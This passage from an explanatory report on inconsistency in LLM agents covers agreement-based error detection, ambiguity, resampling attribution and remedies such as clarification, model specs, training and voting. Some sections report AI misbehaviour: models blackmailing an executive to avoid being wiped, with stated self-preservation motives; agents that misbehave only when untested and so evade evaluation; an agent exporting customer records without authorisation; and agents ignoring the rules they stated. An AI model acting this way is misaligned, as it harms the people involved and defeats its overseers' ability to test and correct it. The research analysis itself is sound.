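Mehta also tried a stricter rule, where the agent answers only if three runs all agree. The last column, again calculated from the published figures, shows how often a single run would have been right on the questions left unanswered.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy when three agree | Left unanswered | Accuracy of one run on unanswered questions |
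|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 46.2% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 38.2% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 44.8% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 35.3% | 70% |

Withholding answers when runs disagree raises accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but it triples the cost of running the agent and leaves 38% to 46% of the questions for someone else to answer. Most of the withheld answers would have been right. Requiring five matching runs raises GPT-5's accuracy only to 90.2% and leaves 52% of the questions unanswered.

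Gemini hardly benefits from this rule, although its failures were the easiest to detect in the first table. For Gemini, that table used the number of different action sequences, while this rule compares answers. Gemini may often have reached the same wrong answer through different sequences of actions.

Taking the majority answer of three runs, instead of withholding answers, added at most 2 points for any model. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that commit an agent to a mistaken course, so its errors repeat across runs and a majority vote can't correct them.

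Detecting an error is also different from correcting it, as Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, shows with a short formula. Suppose software replaces every flagged answer with a new attempt. Let e be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, r the chance that a new attempt corrects a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta=P(\text{flagged})\left[er-(1-e)h\right]$$

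Accurately flagging wrong answers does not improve results if the new attempts are wrong too. In one of Sethi's small tests, agreement between answers to reworded prompts detected errors with an AUROC of 0.99, but replacing the flagged answers changed no outcomes and took more than four times as many calls to the model. A flagged case therefore needs a person or system that can solve it.

### Confident and wrong

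For some models, agreement between runs is a weak guarantee that an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each test. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached the same level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. The questions were multiple choice, and some of the agreement came from a bias towards options in particular positions. An agent that writes its own answer wouldn't have that bias, though it could have others.

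Newer models also make confident mistakes. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that the 10% of answers with the most agreement across ten samples were 87% accurate. The top 10% by the models' stated confidence were 90% accurate, and the top 10% by the paper's own method, which learns from past attempts, were 98% accurate. But stated confidence was nearly useless in Mehta's tests, so an overseer should test both agreement and stated confidence on the model being overseen.

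Disagreement between runs also becomes less informative as agents become more consistent. On one set of tool-calling tasks in *Proxy Confidence* (2026), the AUROC of self-agreement fell as unanimous answers became more common, with a correlation of −0.96. If every run agrees on every question, disagreement can't separate the good answers from the bad ones. A developer who makes an agent more consistent without making it more accurate therefore removes a warning that the overseer was using.

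### When several answers are good

Every question so far has had one right answer. The manager's request for the number of active customers has one only if the manager has a particular definition of "active" in mind. An overseer who flags disagreement would do the following.

| What the manager wants | Ten runs | Overseer's response | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either definition will do | 4,200 six times, 6,100 four times | Flags the task | No: every run is acceptable |
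| The 90-day count | 4,200 six times, 6,100 four times | Flags the task | Yes |
| The 90-day count | 4,200 ten times | Accepts 4,200 | No: every run is wrong |
| The 30-day count | 4,200 ten times | Accepts 4,200 | Yes |

The overseer sees only the middle two columns, so they can't tell the false alarm from the real one, or the shared mistake from a correct answer. The third row is a case of semantic collapse.

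*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) demonstrates both faults with 539 questions, each in three versions. One version has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has more than one. The third is too vague to answer without clarification. The researchers tested 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models.

When a question had several good answers, correct answers looked more uncertain, as probability theory predicts. If a model divides its probability equally among N good answers, a common measure of uncertainty gives log N, instead of the 0 it gives when all the probability is on one answer. When a question was too vague, the models usually picked one reading and kept to it, so they looked more certain than they did on questions they got wrong. They almost never asked what the question meant.

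A measure based on agreement between samples scored 0.51 at ranking answers by quality for the single-answer questions, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.39 for questions with several good answers and 0.32 when all three versions were mixed together, as they would be in real use.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same weakness with questions from real people, such as "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where the answer could be dyslexia or an anagram. Greater uncertainty went with more errors on clear questions, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was similar whether uncertainty was high or low. Accounting for which questions were ambiguous improved error prediction.

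### Ask the manager or check the query?

An overseer who could tell whether runs disagree because the request is unclear or because the agent is unstable would know how to respond. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these causes at the drug company Bayer, where staff ask a database questions such as "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" The question doesn't specify whether patients must be over 18 now or must have been over 18 when they were diagnosed.

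Their method has a model list several interpretations, then generates three database queries for each. If answers differ between interpretations but agree within each one, the system should ask the user what they meant. If answers vary within a single interpretation, a person should check the queries. In the manager's case, if every 30-day query returned 4,200 and every 90-day query returned 6,100, the system should ask the manager which period they meant. If three 30-day queries returned 4,200, 3,900 and 4,700, a person should check the queries.

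When the researchers supplied the interpretations, variation in answers within each interpretation predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.60 for the overall spread of answers. That advantage disappeared when the model had to produce the interpretations itself. The method still helped sort queries, since the quarter with high scores for both ambiguity and instability contained 48 of the 95 errors. But 492 of the 540 queries in that group were correct, so a reviewer would spend most of their time confirming correct answers.

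Asking a model for possible interpretations may also expose a wrong reading that all its runs share. A model that uses a 30-day window in every run might still list 90 days when asked what "active" could mean. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) instead has a second model read the answers and diagnose why they disagree, so it can't help when all the answers match.

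### Restarting a run partway through

Variation can also help an auditor explain a run. In resampling, the auditor keeps the run up to a chosen step, lets the model continue from there many times, and records the outcomes. The effect of step i is the change it makes to the chance of an outcome:

$$\text{effect}_i=P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{steps }1,\dots,i)-P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{steps }1,\dots,i-1)$$

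Run A from the first section counted 4,200 customers and advised the manager to spend more. Suppose the agent uses the 30-day rule in 60% of runs. It compares the 30-day count with last quarter's 4,500 in 75% of those runs and with a lower figure from a year earlier in the rest. After a 90-day count, it always finds that numbers are rising and advises against spending more.

| Run A, up to and including | Continuations that advise spending more | Effect of the step |
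|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | 45% | – |
| The 30-day query | 75% | +30 points |
| The comparison with last quarter | 100% | +25 points |
| "Numbers are falling, so we should spend more" | 100% | 0 |

Resampling shows that the outcome was settled before the agent wrote the last sentence of run A, but somebody who read only that run might take the sentence for the reason.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a model screens job applicants. When the model's reasoning contained "Therefore, the answer is no", its final answer was "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect on that answer.

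They also applied the method to a test in which an AI learns that a company is about to wipe it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Some chains contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader could easily take for the motive.

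A model may repeat an idea after it has been removed, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how the models responded. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect. The models could still have had a motive they didn't write down, and the researchers don't treat the result as definitive.

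The same researchers used resampling to trace an influence that the reasoning never mentioned. They told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, then copied parts of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The bias usually built up gradually, so an auditor who searched the text for one false statement might find none.

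Resampling takes a lot of compute, and it works only where outcomes vary. For the study of job applicants, the researchers chose prompts that produced both "yes" and "no" answers. If the manager's agent always counted over 30 days, an auditor would learn nothing about that choice by restarting it just before the query. The auditor would have to change something, for example by removing the folder of old reports.

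### Finding the step that caused a failure

Restarting an agent is harder than restarting a chain of reasoning, because the auditor must also restore the agent's files and databases. The results need careful interpretation because redrawing one step also redraws every later step, as Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay*. If an auditor restarts run A before its query and the advice changes, the cause might be a different definition of "active" or a different comparison. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) adds that a step may matter almost entirely because it changes what the agent chooses to do next.

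Many researchers avoid these difficulties by having a person or a model read failed runs and label the causes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that such a reader can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests such diagnoses in a simulated online shop. A model reads a failed run and proposes replacing one action. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, makes the change, and lets the original agent continue, repeating this five times. It also runs the agent five times from the same point with its original action. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one, so the model gets no credit for success the agent might have had anyway. If the agent succeeds four times with the new action and once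 with its own, the diagnosis scores 60 points.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models at diagnosing 62 failed runs, with 51.3 points, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of five models at supervising live ones. Supervising live runs was harder in some ways, since supervisors didn't know whether a run would fail and could step in only before an irreversible action.

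Canale and Soulis kept only failures in which the agent succeeded at most 20% of the time when restarted without a correction. This selection makes repairs easier to measure, but the results don't show how well models diagnose failures that recur less often.

### Is an inconsistent agent less dangerous?

In an essay on the "hot mess" theory, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that many fears about superintelligent AI assume that everything the AI does serves one goal. People are the most intelligent animals, yet they often undermine their own plans, so a very capable AI might do the same. Hägele and colleagues later took up this idea in their work on error incoherence.

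If this is right, an inconsistent agent should struggle with any harmful project that takes many steps. If it has a 90% chance of staying on course at each step, independently of the others, it would complete a 20-step plan only about 12% of the time.

But the steps of a run aren't independent. Runs often diverge at an early choice, which the agent may then follow steadily. In the blackmail test, planning sentences tended to return after researchers removed them, which suggests that a model that attempts blackmail in only some runs may still persist once it starts. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the essay's forum version, objects more broadly that people are a hot mess and still build helicopters and roads, so a system that is good at achieving outcomes is dangerous even if it is a hot mess.

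Many harms take only one action, such as exporting customer records. For these, inconsistency can make an agent more dangerous, because intermittent misbehaviour is easier to miss in testing. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, withdraws the agent if it misbehaves in any of them, and otherwise releases it for a million uses. If the agent misbehaves with probability p, the expected number of incidents is

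$$1{,}000{,}000\times p(1-p)^{10}$$

| Chance of misbehaving in a run | Chance of passing all ten tests | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.1% | about 490 |
| 10% | 35% | about 34,900 |
| 1% | 90% | about 9,000 |
| 0.1% | 99% | about 990 |

An agent that always misbehaves causes no incidents, because the developer never releases it. The most harmful rate of misbehavior is one in eleven, which is low enough that the developer fairly often releases the agent and high enough that the agent then does a lot of damage.

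This reply has more direct evidence than the original argument. Agents given skills with hidden attacks carried out the attacks in only some runs, so a single test could have missed the danger. The errors that Hägele and colleagues studied, however, don't show whether a model with a harmful aim would lose track of it.

The calculation assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. An agent could pass all ten tests, with no disagreement between runs, if it misbehaves only when it detects that nobody is testing it.

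## What reduces unwanted variation, and what does it cost?

People can reduce unwanted variation by specifying the choices a task leaves open, having the agent ask about them, training the agent to be consistent, or combining several runs. They can also have the agent report its choices, which makes the variation easier to manage. None of these methods ensures that the agent makes the right choice. If it consistently makes a wrong one, an error that used to affect some runs will affect all of them.

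### Saying more in the instruction

The manager can end the discrepancy between 4,200 and 6,100 by asking for the number of customers who bought something in the last 90 days. This takes only a few extra words, but the manager has to realise that the definition matters.

Writing down every choice takes much longer. In the earlier example of a task with five two-way choices, settling one of them raises the chance that two runs match from 4% to only 7%. An author with limited time should therefore start with the choices that could change the conclusion.

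The experiments by Pu and colleagues suggest which details matter most. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every fully specified task at least once in three runs. It solved only 37% when the researchers deleted a constraint, such as a threshold, 41% when they deleted a data source, and 42% when they deleted part of the goal. It still solved 92% when they deleted background knowledge, though only 12 tasks tested this.

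A vague detail can be worse than a missing one. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas omitting the detail entirely could prompt them to ask for it.

Longer instructions don't always help. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements. But underspecified prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording, with accuracy sometimes falling by more than 20%. Stating every requirement didn't reliably solve this, because models can follow only a limited number of instructions at once and requirements can conflict. The study tested changes of model and prompt, not repeated runs, but an agent that overlooks one instruction in a long list could overlook a different one on each run.

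Software can add some of the detail. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work by Sarkar and colleagues in which automatic rewriting of users' instructions improved the responses. But the rewriting program has to guess what the user meant, so the instructions it gives the agent may already specify 30 days.

A precise instruction also excludes good solutions. If most of the company's customers reorder every two months, a careful analyst might reject a 30-day count, but an agent told to use 30 days will produce that count every time.

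### Letting the agent ask

An agent that asks "30 days or 90?" lets the manager settle the choice without having to foresee it. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested how much this helps with the 500 software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified. They compared three settings:

- **Full:** the agent receives the original description of the problem.
- **Hidden:** it receives a summary without the important details, and nobody answers questions.
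- **Interaction:** it receives the summary and must question a simulated user who has the full description.

With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had in the full setting. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of theirs, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Every model did significantly better with interaction than in the hidden setting, but significantly worse than in the full setting.

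That test required the agents to ask questions. Without such an instruction, they almost never asked any. The researchers then made asking optional, gave each agent either the full description or the summary, and tried three levels of encouragement to ask. The table shows each model's results at the level where it best distinguished the full description from the summary.

| Model | Asked when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
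|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 91% | 24% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 34% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked clarifying questions almost regardless of the input it received, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, however strongly it was encouraged to. These models are old, but their behaviour shows that a general instruction to ask when something is unclear works only if the agent can recognise what is unclear.

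Asking good questions also takes some preparation. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 and obtained almost as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with 6.0.

#### What a question costs

Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions and let them decide whether to use it. The table gives the share of 100 MCP-Atlas tasks that each model solved at least once in three runs.

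| Model | Complete task | Details missing | Missing, but the agent can ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The test included only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could all solve, which explains the three scores of 100%. Asking for clarification recovered more than half of the loss for GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models, but less than half for the two Gemini models, which asked least often. The gains were much smaller on a set of office tasks, at 4 to 7 percentage points.

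Asking a question interrupts someone, and the agent may have to wait for the answer. To see how agents respond to this, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user. One described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer. Another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Without asking any questions, the agent reached 39.3% of the tasks' checkpoints (intermediate goals).

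| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Checkpoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 64.9% |
| Colleague with other work | 241 | 63.1% |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% |
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |

The agent gained 16.7 points by asking the executive 124 questions. It asked the supervisor 142 more questions and gained a further 8.9 points, about half as much per question. The agent evidently dropped many of its less useful questions when asking seemed burdensome, but it dropped some useful ones too.

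Neither study reports how asking affected the agreement between repeated runs, and an agent that asks only sometimes can become less consistent. Suppose the manager wants the 90-day count and the agent always uses 30 days. Every run fails, so its outcome consistency is 1, the maximum. If the agent starts asking in half its runs, those runs succeed and its outcome consistency drops to 0. The manager gets the right count more often, but a developer who looked only at consistency would reject the change.

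The answer can also be wrong. A manager in a hurry may say "30 days, I suppose", and if the agent saves that answer for later, the mistake will recur in every report.

### Standing guidance

A developer can supply defaults once instead of answering the same questions every day. AI companies do this for their models in published documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec relies more on rules.

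OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec combines fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, with defaults that apply when the user hasn't stated a preference. Some defaults hold unless the user explicitly overrides them, while context can override others, called guidelines. The Model Spec illustrates the need for defaults with a request for code, which a model could answer with a detailed explanation or with just the code. OpenAI says that the model's behaviour would be less predictable if it tried to work out the better answer from general principles each time.

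OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also claims that specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts". The claim is part of an argument for writing guidance down and isn't a measured result.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update removes much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want.

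Replacing specific guidance with judgement could increase variation, according to OpenAI's reasoning in March. The effect may be small, because most of the retired guidance concerned style, and Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one in practice. The greater use of memory could make an agent more consistent for one user, who no longer has to repeat a preference, but could also give users with different histories different answers to the same request.

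A written default also works only if the model follows it. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

#### Gaps in the guidance

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that such documents fail to settle. They used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that each put two values in conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. The model has to choose between following the request and giving sound business advice.

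Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores. They also checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time. All five broke it in 0.7% of the cases where disagreement was low and 9.7% of the cases where it was highest.

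If the document were clear, a wide range of answers should make it more likely that at least one complied. The researchers therefore attribute many of the shared failures to the document, and they found principles that contradict each other when they read individual cases. Harder requests could also produce more disagreement and more failures. In another sample of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five answers complied 17.9% of the time. In those cases, the Model Spec permitted several quite different answers, much as the manager's request permits two counts.

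The study measured disagreement between models, which helps locate gaps in the guidance. It doesn't show whether one model fills a gap differently from run to run, because each model might answer a given request the same way every time.

No company's general guidance will define "active" for the manager, so the manager's colleagues have to write their own rule. Coding agents often read such rules from a file called AGENTS.md. These files can grow too long, and OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit them to avoid "bloated context". A mistake in one of these files does more damage than a mistake in a single request, because it is repeated in every run that reads the file.

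### Training for consistency

Developers can also train an agent so that its runs agree. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, do this by rewarding a model for being in situations from which two runs are likely to continue in the same way. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the agent repeatedly on each training task at temperature 1.
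2. Have a language model compare the actions that two runs take at the same step, and score each pair 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear.
3. Train a small network to predict, from the transcript so far, how much two runs will disagree from that point on.
4. Fine-tune the agent with a reward that is higher when the predicted disagreement is lower.

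The predicted quantity is called recursive semantic divergence (RSD). If s is the transcript so far, and aₜ and a′ₜ are the actions that two independent runs take t steps later, then

$$\text{RSD}(s)=E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,d(a_t,a'_t)\right]$$

where d is the score from the second step. The researchers set γ to 0.8, so each step counts 20% less than the one before. An early disagreement that leads to others still adds up to a high total, which a comparison of single steps would miss.

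The table below gives the formula's totals for the manager's runs from the first section. Each run has three actions, and every difference counts as a contradiction. The last row is the researchers' example, in which two runs book the same hotel and flight in opposite orders.

| Pair of runs | First action | Second action | Third action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (export instead of query) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
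| A and D (same count, opposite advice) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.44 |
| A and C (different count, opposite advice) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.44 |
| Hotel first or flight first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.80 |

The method penalises the harmless change of order more than it penalises runs A and D for giving the manager opposite advice. On an underdetermined task, it would train the agent to avoid good alternatives as well as bad ones.

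#### Lower variation in seven of eight settings

Abichandani and colleagues tested four small Qwen models on two benchmarks, τ²-bench (airline customer service) and ToolSandbox (general tool use). They measured how quickly each agent made progress in eight runs of each task, and divided the standard deviation across runs by the mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, fell in seven of the eight settings, by up to 50.5%.

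The ratio can fall because runs vary less or because the average rises, and average progress rose in all eight settings. The last column shows a rough estimate of the standard deviation, calculated by multiplying each published ratio by the average progress.

| Benchmark and model | Coefficient of variation | Rough standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.90 → 0.44 | 0.24 → 0.15 |
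| ToolSandbox, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.38 → 0.28 | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.74 → 0.66 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.32 → 0.91 | 0.26 → 0.25 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.78 → 0.89 | 0.19 → 0.25 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.44 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.24 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.48 → 0.43 | 0.29 → 0.28 |

By this estimate, the spread fell by more than 15% in only two settings. In most of the others, the agents improved mainly in performance rather than consistency.

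Comparing actions directly gives equally mixed results. For Qwen-2.5-7B, training cut the disagreement between runs by 52.8% on ToolSandbox but left it unchanged on τ²-bench. The Qwen-2.5 models had only eight test tasks per benchmark, so a single task can have a large effect. For example, in the one setting where the ratio rose, average progress on one τ²-bench task fell from 0.375 to 0.125, which is consistent with the agent finishing the task in three of eight runs before training and one of eight afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that their method may reinforce unsuccessful behaviour.

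An agent that always failed in the same way would earn the highest possible reward, because the reward ignores success. Abichandani and colleagues think their agents avoided this because they started out fairly competent. Adding a reward for progress, which might guard against such failure, made the agent's progress slower and more variable in their one test, perhaps because the extra reward came too rarely to guide the training.

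This remedy requires access to the model's weights, many runs for training, and probably retraining for each kind of work. A customer of a hosted model can only choose among the models on offer. Choosing by consistency alone could favour an agent that consistently fails, so pass^k is a safer criterion.

### Combining several runs

A user can run the agent several times and take the majority answer. If 60% of the agent's runs return 4,200 and 40% return 6,100, the majority of three runs will be 4,200 with probability

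$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=64.8\%$$

| Runs in each vote | Votes won by 4,200 | Chance that two votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 65% | 54% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

Taking a majority vote of three runs triples the cost and hardly improves consistency when answers split 60 to 40. Voting works better when one answer is much more common. If 90% of runs return 4,200, two votes of three runs each agree 95% of the time, compared with 82% for two single runs. But voting selects the more common answer even when the other is better. If the manager wants the 90-day count, which 40% of runs return, a single run is wrong 60% of the time and a vote of 101 runs is wrong 98% of the time.

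Outputs from different runs sometimes can't be combined. Averaging 4,200 and 6,100 gives 5,150, which isn't the number of active customers under either definition. Combining half of one software fix with half of another may produce code that doesn't run. Voting separately on each part of an analysis can also produce a contradiction, as three of the manager's runs show.

| Run | Definition | Compared with | Advice |
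|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 days | Last quarter | Spend more |
| C | 90 days | Last quarter | Don't spend more |
| D | 30 days | A year earlier | Don't spend more |
| **Majority** | **30 days** | **Last quarter** | **Don't spend more** |

The majority's method, a 30-day count compared with last quarter, is the one used in run A. It led run A to recommend spending more, which contradicts the majority's recommendation. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Voting on whole runs would avoid the contradiction, but all three runs differ here, so none would win.

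Voting among several live runs is risky when an action is difficult or impossible to undo. OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples. If an agent has a 5% chance of emailing the wrong customer, three live runs have a 14% chance of doing so at least once, and voting afterwards can't undo it. The runs have to take place in copies of the system, or stop at a plan, so that only the run that wins the vote is carried out for real. Even then, the real customer may reply differently from the simulated one.

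Instead of taking a vote among runs, a system can have a reviewing agent pick the best one. On CoworkerBench, a perfect reviewer with three runs to choose from would raise Astra 6.2's success rate from about 68% to 84%. Real reviewers are less reliable. The five models that reviewed the television station's runs approved of the unauthorised offer every time, so a system that relied on them could have picked a run that made the offer.

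The rule for combining judges' verdicts can affect the result as much as the choice of judges. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers complied with the Model Spec, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. The 9.7% figure for shared failures is from a majority vote of the three, and it would be 49.4% if one judge's objection were enough to fail an answer.

### Stating the choices

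An agent can also leave the variation in place and tell the reader which interpretation it chose. If the agent reports in run A that 4,200 customers bought something in the last 30 days, and in run C that 6,100 did so in the last 90, both statements are true and the manager has no contradiction to resolve. This adds one clause to each report.

The advice is harder to reconcile, because runs A and C recommend opposite things. To be useful, run A's report would have to include the fact that a 90-day count would have reversed its advice. The agent can learn this only by trying the other definition. Five two-way choices make 32 combinations to try, and a reader won't want to see them all. A short report would mention only the choices that change the conclusion.

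According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's updated Model Spec similarly directs the model to cover the different readings of an ambiguous question where it can, and to ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where necessary.

Agents can disclose only the alternatives they think of. None of the 150 stock-market agents used the period-to-period changes that most human teams preferred, so their lists of alternatives might well have left that method out. An agent may also describe its own choices inaccurately. In the immigration study, some agents stated a decision rule in their plans and then ignored it.

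Reporting the results of several runs avoids some of these limits because it relies on what the agent did rather than what it says. But ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and if they all share a mistake, as in semantic collapse, the report will show no spread and the mistake will look like a reliable result.

### Which level does each remedy act on?

| Remedy | Level it mainly affects | Main cost | How it can repeat one error |
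|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller instruction | Whichever level the author specifies | Author's effort; lost alternatives | The author specifies the wrong rule |
| Asking | Product and verdict | Interruptions and delay | The agent saves a hasty answer and reuses it |
| Standing guidance | All three | Upkeep; longer inputs | One bad default reaches every run |
| Training | Path, and through it the others | Many runs; access to the weights | The reward reinforces a failing habit |
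| Combining runs | Product or verdict | Several times the computing | The more common mistake wins the vote |
| Stating choices | None directly; explains product and verdict | Reader's time; extra analysis | Every report omits the same alternative |

A remedy at one level can leave the others unchanged. A vote among runs A, B and D on the number of customers would be unanimous, but it wouldn't undo run B's export of the customer records or change run D's opposite advice. The privacy officer would need a rule against exports, and the manager would need to decide which earlier figure to compare with. Deterministic inference acts on all three levels, but it only repeats whatever the agent happened to choose.
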